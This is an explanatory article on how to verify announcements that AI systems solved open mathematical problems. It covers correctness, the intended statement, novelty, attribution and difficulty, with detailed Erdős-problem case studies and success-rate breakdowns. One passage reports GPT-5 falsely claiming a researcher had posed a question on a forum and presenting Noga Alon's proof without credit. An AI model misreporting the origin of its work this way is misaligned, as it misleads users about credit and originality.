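# How to check claims that an AI system has solved an open mathematical problem

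## What it means to say that AI solved an open problem

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question whose answer nobody knows. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not yet proved. A correct proof, which is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement, settles a conjecture. So does a counterexample, which is a single case where the statement fails. Since October 2025, AI companies and amateurs using their chatbots have announced hundreds of results on open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics, but not all of these announcements have held up.

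The planar unit distance problem is a good example. The problem is to find how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart as the number of points grows. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured a limit. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős's limit allows. This disproves the conjecture but does not by itself answer the original question, since better arrangements may exist. Mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

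Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before his death in 1996, often with a cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a public website. He picks the problems he finds interesting rather than trying to include them all, and he rewrites a statement where Erdős's wording is hard to follow. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems in the collection on 17 October 2026, 576 resolved and 645 open.

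The list is a convenient testing ground for AI because it is large, ranges from easy to very hard problems, and leans towards number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), where language models have done best. But "open" there means only that Bloom currently believes the problem is unsolved. He warns in a disclaimer under the unsolved problems that a paper he has not seen may already contain the solution. He advises visitors to search for themselves before they put serious effort into a problem.

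Many AI announcements now come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small trusted program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps. Mathematicians call such a proof a formal proof.

### Five claims in one sentence

To say that AI solved an open problem is to make five claims: that the proof is correct, that it answers the question mathematicians meant to ask, that the result is new, that the AI system and not its users did the work, and that the problem was hard enough for a solution to matter. Any of these can be false while the other four are true. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, makes similar distinctions. A machine-checked proof establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not whether the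 statement expresses the intended question, whether someone had already proved it, whether it is important, or who contributed what.

Correctness is the claim we have the best tools to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, and within a day it withdrew three because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That is a low rate, but a day is a short time to find mistakes. Lean can check proofs more reliably, even those too long for a person to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that they had confirmed every step with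 several different proof checkers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

A correct proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement, and this mistake is easy to make. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes an automated scan of 34,890 functional analysis papers, which found 42,483 passages that looked like open problems. An attempt on one of these may misread the question, miss a hypothesis, or prove only a related statement. Lean can't catch these errors, because its kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. On the day Alpöge published, the mathematician Yates (2026) wrote in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would still have to check that the theorem in the Lean code was the Riemann hypothesis.

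People sometimes mistake a result for the solution to a different problem. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company stated plainly that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis itself. Scientific American published an article titled *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, which suggests that the distinction still needed explaining.

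The best-known failure so far concerned novelty. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found them in the existing literature. Bloom, whose site listed the ten as open, replied that the label meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution, and he called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed the problem either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which presents a system for testing novelty automatically, starts from the fact that models can produce theorems that are formally correct but already known. A theorem that is missing from Lean's standard library is not necessarily new, since much published mathematics exists only in ordinary prose.

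A result may also be new without containing a new idea. Scientific American reported that the key step in one proof by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Many good papers by humans do the same, so this hardly disqualifies the proof, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether models can invent methods.

Whether the AI did the work is a matter of degree. Liam Price, an amateur, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Alpöge, by contrast, made repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, each meant to get closer, and his own expertise played a major part, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes. In July, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg,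 2026) had covered Alpöge and Claude's solution of another famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own list of open problems, uses the label "human + AI" where a model was instrumental but did not work autonomously.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sensibly proposes that a system should not be rated highly for autonomy if experts quietly fix its reasoning. Applying this rule requires a record of who did what, and institutions are still deciding how to act on that information. According to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, in early December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided who should get the million dollars it offers for the Riemann hypothesis, under rules that predate these AI systems.

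The last of the five, difficulty, is also the vaguest. For a few problems, nobody doubts it. One example is the question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, that OpenAI answered in September 2026. Quanta Magazine explains the question as whether a tiny part of the fluid can begin to flow infinitely quickly. It is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. Most open problems are less famous, and even fame is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Adamczewski (2026) points out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

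The other four claims can all be true of a problem that stayed open only because nobody had spent a day on it, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a 1987 paper on tilings ends with the question of whether the bound in its sixth lemma also holds for odd numbers. Nobody works on the question until 2026, when a company gives it to its model with no further guidance and the model returns a two-page proof. Lean verifies the proof, and the paper's author, now retired, confirms that the Lean statement matches her question. A thorough search finds no earlier solution, and the company's logs show that no person contributed to the argument. The company announces that AI has solved a problem open for 39 years, which is true. Then a graduate student who has not seen the proof settles the question in an afternoon, using the method of the original lemma.

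### Tao's template for claims about capability

Nobody can work out from one solved problem, even a hard one, how often the system succeeds or at what cost. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao proposes a template for making claims about what AI can do more precise. Slightly shortened, it reads: soon, some AI tools will, at some cost and under some human supervision, manage some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some standard of correctness and quality.

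The strength of the claim depends on how each "some" is filled in. In a weak version, a tool with expert help and an unlimited budget occasionally proves a useful lemma. In a strong version, a public model working alone and for a few dollars usually solves problems that specialists cannot. People who disagree about whether AI "can do research mathematics" may have different versions in mind. According to Tao, the stakes also depend on the version. If even the weak versions were false, mathematicians could carry on largely as before, but if the strongest were true, their present customs would be very hard to keep.

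Announcements differ in how much of the template they fill in. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its most capable agent had autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. This gives the tool, the cost, the supervision (none), the kind of task and the success rate (about 2.5%). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from Astra in August 2026. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each result and published Lean versions of the proofs. OpenAI did not give the prompts or the number of problems on which it had spent similar sums without success, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

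Even when an entry looks complete, readers may need to check how much people helped. First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians ran in February 2026, gave entrants a week to try their models on ten research questions unlikely to be in any training data. OpenAI said its model had worked with "limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems.

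Tao's complaint about the public evidence is that people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Earlier in 2026 he had described the models' record, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". His essay names four things that announcements frequently leave undisclosed:

- the number of attempts
- the amount of human scaffolding, meaning the help people gave in setting up and steering the system
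- the computing power spent
- the degree of contamination, meaning how much of the solution already existed in earlier literature

Scaffolding affects whether the AI did the work, and contamination affects whether the result is new. The number of attempts and the computing power used do not affect any of the five claims. A proof found on the thousandth try, at a cost of a million dollars, is as correct and new as any other. Both figures matter for predicting how the system will do on the next problem, which is why most people outside mathematics care about these announcements.

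Pressure to disclose grew in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, with nine unpaid members, according to AGMAI's own *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked AI companies to publish, for every result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. For large releases, it also asked how the company chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the models had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI supplied part of this information with its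 October manuscripts, disclosing that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

### The main announcements, October 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Who | Announcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Kevin Weil, OpenAI | Ten Erdős problems "solved" by GPT-5; the solutions were already in the literature | Smithsonian Magazine |
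| Nov 2025 | Tao and colleagues, with Google DeepMind | Small improvements on 23 of 67 problems, using DeepMind's AlphaEvolve | Quanta Magazine |
| 25 Dec 2025 | Kevin Barreto and Liam Price | Erdős Problem 333, with GPT-5.2; Erdős had resolved it in 1977 | Quanta Magazine |
| 4 Jan 2026 | Barreto and Price | Erdős Problem 728, with GPT-5.2 Pro | Quanta Magazine |
| Jan 2026 | Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős problems examined: four solved, old solutions found for nine | Quanta Magazine |
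| Feb 2026 | First Proof entrants | More than half of ten research questions | Quanta Magazine |
| May 2026 | Price, Barreto, Tao and others | Erdős Problem 1196, on primitive sets, with GPT-5.4 Pro | Quanta Magazine |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 9 of 353 open Erdős problems | Quanta Magazine |
| 20 May 2026 | OpenAI | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Alpöge, with Claude Fable 5 | The Jacobian conjecture | Roytburg |
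| 1 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Ten results by Astra | OpenAI |
| 10 Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Better bound on the zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic |
| 12 Aug 2026 | Three people and Claude | Hadamard matrix of order 668 (date of Epoch AI's listing) | Epoch AI |
| 8 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | The Navier–Stokes prize problem | Quanta Magazine |
| 21 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | More than 100 open problems | OpenAI |
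| 6 Oct 2026 | OpenAI | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Retraction Watch |
| 20 Nov 2026 | Alpöge, with Claude | The Riemann hypothesis | Williams |
| 20 Nov 2026 | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge | A stronger Navier–Stokes result | Williams |
| 24 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Papers on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the sunflower conjecture and the speed of matrix multiplication | AIAIAI.FYI |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | A new approach to problems behind quantum-resistant cryptography | AIAIAI.FYI |

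## Searching the literature for earlier solutions

The ten Erdős problems that Kevin Weil announced in October 2025 came from a successful literature search. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT as a way to check what others had published. He gave it Erdős Problem 339, which asks how common certain sums of whole numbers are, and it pointed him to a paper with the answer. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from his academic post to work at OpenAI, and they looked for more problems with published solutions.

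Sawhney and Sellke describe their method in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For every problem marked open on Bloom's site, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. They found the references generally accurate and easy to check, and saw no invented papers, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

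Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Weil, in a post that is no longer available, called them "previously unsolved" and said they had "all been open for decades", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. He accurately wrote that GPT-5 had "found" the solutions, but next to "unsolved" the word suggested that the model had worked them out itself. After Bloom's correction, OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had located existing papers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

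Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had asked for references, and the model supplied them. The same project also produced some new mathematics. GPT-5 contributed an idea that, together with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site, let Sawhney and Sellke settle Problem 848, which was not one of the ten.

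### Why published solutions go unnoticed

When Bloom labels a problem "open", he means only that he knows of no solution. Sawhney and Sellke write that in practice the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. That is still weak evidence that the problem is unsolved, because a solution may be somewhere a search is unlikely to reach.

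Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham with many other problems, and any of the roughly 700 papers citing it might contain the answer. The solution to Problem 515, about integrals of complex functions along a path, is in a 1984 paper that proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. A side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke solves Problem 1043. The reviewer for the standard database of mathematical papers overlooked the comment, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. Searching by problem number doesn't help either, because Bloom assigned the numbers and no older paper uses them.

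Sometimes people solve a problem without knowing that anyone has posed it. A remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős Problem 1089, about how many distances a set of points must determine, but the paper's authors seem unaware that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Both cases appear in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about running the company's research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems.

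Feng and colleagues also explain why AI results on this list so often turn out to be old, when in their experience human results rarely do. The AI solutions are so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them. A mathematician who needs such a fact proves it in a passing line or never publishes it. So the problems that an AI system is most likely to solve are also the ones most likely to have a forgotten solution. They think it plausible that people had already found every AI solution that still had no known predecessor when the paper was written.

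### Rediscoveries and near misses

Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. One section lists AI proofs with no known predecessor, and another lists AI proofs of results that turned out to be in the literature. When somebody finds an earlier solution, the entry moves from the first section to the second. The wiki also gives reasons for caution in judging AI's abilities from these entries, including that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Feng and colleagues name four Erdős problems (281, 333, 397 and 1026) for which people announced a new AI-assisted result and then learned of earlier work.

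Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333. He said that, to the best of his and Liam Price's knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved autonomously before any human. Within hours, another user pointed to an existing solution in Erdős's own 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches and added that he had now "fallen for this twice". Aletheia had already found the 1977 solution during its run of 2 to 9 December, but DeepMind had not yet published the results.

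Problem 397 took longer. It concerns the central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(k) that count the ways to choose k things from 2k: C(2) is 6, C(3) is 20, C(4) is 70. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether only finitely many products of distinct numbers from this sequence equal a product of other numbers from it. The answer is no, and a short construction shows it. The ratio of C(k) to the number before it is 2(2k − 1)/k, so one can choose indices that make the ratios cancel. For every k from 3 upwards,

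C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

With k = 3, this becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). It holds because C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), and C(2) × C(6) = 5,544 is exactly 3.96 times C(3) × C(4) = 1,400.

Aletheia found this construction in December 2025. In January 2026 the software engineer Neel Somani got the same construction from GPT-5.2 Pro. Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* contrasted this result with the October affair and cited Tao for the view that the proof was original. On 19 January, Çelebi (2026) still called it original in *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes*. By 5 February, somebody had noticed that it was essentially the third problem on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical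 Olympiad. Feng and colleagues mention that one poster on an olympiad forum had called that problem "too easy". A search of research papers would have missed it because it had never appeared in one.

Somani's next success, Problem 281, looked stronger. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* recounts that a forum user, KoishiChan, then pointed out that the answer follows from two theorems, one from 1966 and one that Erdős proved with Harold Davenport in 1936. Nobody, including Erdős, seems to have combined them for this purpose before.

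Problem 728 is the hardest of these cases to classify, because searches have found an earlier method but no earlier solution. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The AI proof shows that the gap can be about as large as the logarithm of n. It first turns the question into one about which numbers divide C(m) = (2m)!/(m!)². By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. The proof then counts the values of m that fail to show that some m produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

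*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a day-by-day account. Barreto announced a first version on 4 January, and a proof answering the question the forum had agreed on followed on 6 January. KoishiChan, who had a good record of finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched and found none. But the method resembled that of *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (Pomerance, 2015), which used carries to show that for any fixed k, m + k divides C(m) for almost every m. The AI proof lets k grow with m and uses a different divisor. Because of the resemblance, forum members asked Pomerance, who replied on 11 January that he could get a similar result by modifying his old argument and adding a lemma. That lemma was identical to one in the AI proof. On 27 January he finished a note, *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, that allows a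 much larger gap than the original AI theorem did.

This makes the AI proof less original than it first seemed, but not a rediscovery. Pomerance already had the statement and a proof of it when he saw how his method would apply. Nobody had asked him the question before, so we don't know how quickly he would have solved it from the question alone. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes Problem 728 as open but minor and within reach of known methods, which seems fair.

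### Four kinds of overlap with earlier work

Earlier work can overlap with an AI proof in four ways. The model may find an earlier paper and cite it, as GPT-5 did for Sawhney and Sellke. It may reproduce a proof from its training data without naming the source. It may arrive at the same argument independently. Or it may combine known methods into a proof that nobody had written down, as in Problem 728. The citation identifies the first case, but the other three can look identical in the output.

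Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs, a question that had interested them for years. GPT-5 at first kept giving the wrong answer, offered several faulty arguments, and falsely claimed that one of them had once asked the question on a web forum. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that about half as many checks are necessary. They then found a construction that matched this bound. Soon afterwards they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was exactly his.

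Guruswami and Gopalan concluded that the model had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source. The conversation had looked like research, with false starts, an objection and then an insight, which is a good reason not to treat such signs of effort as evidence that a model found a proof independently. When queried later in a new conversation, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

**Reasoning logs**, which outsiders usually don't have, show what a model looked up while it worked. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs for four solutions that turned out to have predecessors, and found that it had not taken any of them directly from the earlier source. For Problem 659, it had not opened a 2014 blog post with nearly the same solution. But logs cannot show what a model absorbed in training. In the log for Problem 1089, Aletheia never opens the 1981 paper with the answer, yet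 it mentions its sequel many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism". For a version of Problem 75, they had trouble telling from the logs whether a different model had rediscovered a 1982 proof or copied it.

**Training cutoffs** can rule out a source that appeared too late for the model to have learned from it. The best example is Problem 935, about numbers whose prime factors are all repeated. Aletheia solved one part of it with the same construction that Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's forum, had posted on the page of a different problem on 20 November 2025. The underlying model's cutoff was earlier, so the comment was not in its training data. Aletheia ran in December and could have looked the comment up, but the logs show that it did not. The cutoff and the logs together rule out copying from van Doorn, but not from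 other sources, and experts have long known the main idea, which comes from the Pell equation. Feng and colleagues consider the whole argument to be at the level of a graduate exercise.

Comparing an AI proof with earlier proofs is more useful when they differ. Tao found the AI proof of Problem 281 "rather different" from earlier proofs, which is decent evidence that the model did not simply recall one. A close match is weaker evidence that a model did, especially for a short argument. Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro gave the same answer to Problem 397 as the olympiad solution. Both may have learned it from olympiad material, or the trick may just be the natural one to try. A match would point strongly to copying only if the proof were long and included arbitrary choices, such as an odd constant or an unnecessary detour.

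To detect recombination, someone who knows the field has to compare the arguments step by step. In the DeepMind paper, which he joined as a co-author, Barreto stresses that the AI solutions he helped produce to Problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 closely follow earlier human arguments. None of these methods can find work that was never public. Liu notes that after OpenAI's ten results in August 2026, researchers raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

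### How to do the search

The longest and most laborious step for Feng and colleagues was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. They had expected correctness to be the hard part. At one stage they counted nine new autonomous solutions. By the time they published, after searching the literature and consulting outside experts, they counted four, although nobody had found a mathematical mistake in the other five. Their experience and the cases above suggest the following procedure.

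1. Go back to the source. Read the paper that posed the question, note its definitions, and look at neighbouring problems by the same author. The part of Problem 935 that Aletheia solved is almost identical to a question in Problem 367 on the same website, but the DeepMind team learned this only when van Doorn told them after publication.

2. Restate the problem. Write down a more general version, the most important special case, and the form it takes in nearby fields. Then read the AI proof and search for the statement to which it reduces the problem. A search for the factorials in Problem 728 is unlikely to lead to Pomerance, but a search for divisors of central binomial coefficients could.

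3. Ask language models, in a new conversation and preferably more than one model. Give the statement and ask for a published solution or partial result, even if a website lists the problem as open. A model can match a question to a theorem in different words, which keyword search does badly. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper about a slightly different question and supplied the short step that connects the two.

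4. Follow the citations. Look at the papers that cite the source of the problem and those that cite the main theorems in the proof. Include surveys, papers in other languages, olympiad archives, blogs and forum comments, since each of these except the last has held the answer to some Erdős problem, and a forum comment held the construction for Problem 935.

5. Read what turns up. A paper may seem to settle the question and use a term in a narrower sense. The 1984 paper covers Problem 515 only if its definition of a subharmonic function allows for points where the function falls to minus infinity. Sawhney and Sellke had to read it closely to confirm that it does.

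6. Write to specialists, starting with the people whose methods the proof resembles. Ask them whether they have seen the result, and also whether their own methods would give it. KoishiChan's search for Problem 728 asked the first question and came back empty. Pomerance could answer the second in a few sentences.

7. Publish the search, with its date, the queries and the models used, even if it found nothing. Bloom, Tao and others now post such reports on the problem pages. Sawhney and Sellke call them a "soft certificate" that no published solution is likely to exist.

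The value of such a certificate depends on the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the obscure problems that AI systems solve have a forgotten solution, and that a careful search finds four out of five of these. A search that finds nothing then lowers the chance of an earlier solution from 50% to about 17%, which is still too high to announce a "first" without a caveat. For the unit distance conjecture, the chance of an earlier solution was tiny before anyone searched. Specialists had worked on it for decades and most of them believed it was true, so a published counterexample would have been big news.

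Earlier solutions are also more likely to turn up as time passes, because more people look for them after an announcement. Van Doorn's correction reached the DeepMind team only after they had posted their paper. A day-old announcement has had almost none of this scrutiny, whatever checks the company did beforehand.

### What a rediscovery is worth

Finding a lost solution is useful in itself. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question, before he came across a solution in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Several people had discussed Problem 339 on Bloom's forum before GPT-5 found the answer. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly through literature search. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers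 reports in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that GPT-5 often helps him find out whether an idea of his is already in the literature. This ability was worth announcing, and Weil would not have had to delete his announcement if he had described it accurately.

Human mathematicians build on old ideas too. Pomerance's note extends his own earlier paper. Quanta Magazine reports that after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Mathematicians don't think less of either result for this. It would be unfair to dismiss the AI proof of Problem 728 for building on earlier work, particularly as Tao said in his first post about it that similar results by similar methods already existed.

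The comparison does not hold for credit. A mathematician who extends Pomerance's method normally knows she is doing so and cites him. GPT-5 gave Guruswami and Gopalan a proof by Alon without naming him, and they could easily have published it as their own. The user, who may be an amateur with no knowledge of the field, or whoever reads the announcement then has to find the source.

An independent rediscovery can be nearly as good as a discovery as evidence of ability. Feng and colleagues list rediscoveries separately from solutions that Aletheia only found in the literature because rediscoveries seem to reveal more about what it can do, even though all the credit belongs to the earlier authors. But it is hard to know whether a rediscovery was independent. If the main idea for Problem 935 did not come from a textbook, Aletheia's solution shows as much skill as it would have if van Doorn had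 never posted his comment.

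## Counting the failures as well as the successes

To predict how a system will do on the next problem, a forecaster needs to know every problem people tried it on, including those it failed to solve. Choosing which problems to try and which results to announce can distort the success rate, even if nobody lies or miscalculates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list holds 100 easy problems, of which a system solves 30%, and 900 hard ones, of which it solves 1%. A developer who tries the whole list gets about 39 solutions from 1,000 problems, or 3.9%. A developer who tries only the easy problems gets 30% from the same system. Now suppose that 50 amateurs divide up the list, try 20 problems each and post only the solutions. They post about 39 solutions and, without meaning to hide anything, leave the other 961 or so attempts unreported.

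Amateurs who try AI on the problems listed on Bloom's site have no reason to post their failed runs. Barreto and Price, for example, began running GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems in batches in December 2025, according to Quanta Magazine. Companies can also leave out their failures. OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it tried in order to get its ten results of August 2026, though the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour of about 500. Any collection of announcements has the same bias. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey that looks closely at 50 such records, 14 of them about Erdős problems, treats them as evidence of what kinds of claim people make and warns against reading them as a count of problems solved.

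Developers often select problems for sensible reasons, such as using computing time on problems their system might solve. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a test set that a Google DeepMind team built from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where contributors also record conjectures. The team started with 2,649 open conjectures and had the company's model Gemini choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". The team's system, AlphaProof Nexus, then resolved 9% of the 500, but that rate is for conjectures an AI model chose partly because they seemed provable. The set is more useful for comparing systems, because the selection is the same for all of them. Newer models resolved between 22% and 30% of it within months.

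### From 700 problems to four new results

The best public record of failures comes from December 2025, when DeepMind's agent Aletheia attempted the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Feng and colleagues report what was left at each stage, and they displayed these figures prominently on Tao's advice.

Aletheia includes a verifier, a component that checks whether a draft proof written in ordinary language is correct. For 212 of the 700 problems, Aletheia returned an answer that the verifier rated as potentially correct. The team had too few experts to read answers to all 700, so any correct proof the verifier rejected is missing from every later figure.

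Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then went through the 212 answers. They worked fast to narrow these to 27 candidates for specialists to examine, and some of their judgements were unreliable as a result. They could not clearly grade 12 of the answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, all of which had satisfied the AI verifier, 137 (more than two thirds) were fundamentally flawed.

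The remaining 63 proofs were valid, but 50 of them answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, usually because the problem statement was faulty or Aletheia had misread a term. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, nine had predecessors in the literature, which Aletheia had either found or repeated without identifying, and four seemed to be new.

| Successes | Out of | Rate | What the rate measures |
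|---|---|---|---|
| 63 valid proofs | 200 graded answers | 31.5% | How often an answer that passed the AI verifier proved something |
| 13 answers to the intended question | 200 graded answers | 6.5% | How often such an answer was any use |
| 13 answers to the intended question | 700 problems | 1.9% | How many entries on the list the run could correct |
| 5 apparently new results (first version of the paper) | 700 problems | 0.7% | New mathematics, as counted in January 2026 |
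| 4 apparently new results (revised version) | 700 problems | 0.6% | New mathematics, as counted on 5 February 2026 |
| 2 complete new solutions | 700 problems | 0.3% | Whole problems newly solved |

An enthusiast could report a success rate of 31.5% and a sceptic 0.7%, and both would be describing the same run accurately. The right figure depends on what one wants to know. Someone planning to hire graders needs the 6.5% figure, which means reading about 15 answers for each useful one. Someone predicting how many new theorems a similar run would produce needs one of the last three rows.

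The 1.9% figure is the easiest to misuse. *From Solvers to Research* points out that it does not measure how often Aletheia proves things, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only looked up, and because nobody has established that all 700 problems were open. The uncertainty about which problems were open makes little difference to the low figures. Even if half of the 700 had forgotten solutions, four new results would be only 1.1% of the rest.

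The last row is there because two of the four new results, on Problems 654 and 1040, settle only one part of a question with several parts. The other two are complete solutions, but the one to Problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems. Only the solution to Problem 1051 struck Feng and colleagues as slightly non-trivial. Four of the five mathematicians who read Aletheia's original answer to that problem accepted it. The fifth rejected it because it justified an important step only by an appeal to "standard comparison theorems". The five argued about it without reaching agreement, so the paper uses the answer from a different run.

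The count of new results, once nine, has fallen over time. The first public version of the paper, in January 2026, listed five new results and eight old ones. The revision of 5 February lists four new and nine old, apparently because Problem 935 was reclassified after van Doorn pointed out his earlier comment. A company that had announced the original nine immediately would have reported a rate of 1.3%, more than twice the present rate. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, so the count may fall further.

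The team complains more broadly that people who claim AI is accelerating science usually cite cases in which a model did something faster than a person would have, and leave out the hours experts spend reading wrong proofs, looking for subtle errors and searching for uncredited sources. In this run, experts read at least 137 wrong proofs and 50 irrelevant ones to find four new results, none of which the team thinks would make a research paper by itself.

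### Nine of 353 formal statements

A second DeepMind team avoided most of the grading by working in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an agent that uses an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate many language-model subagents as they attempt a proof. The agent can also use AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems. The team ran it on all 353 Erdős problems in Formal Conjectures, a collection of conjectures written in Lean. It solved nine, or 2.5%, including two questions that had been open for 56 years.

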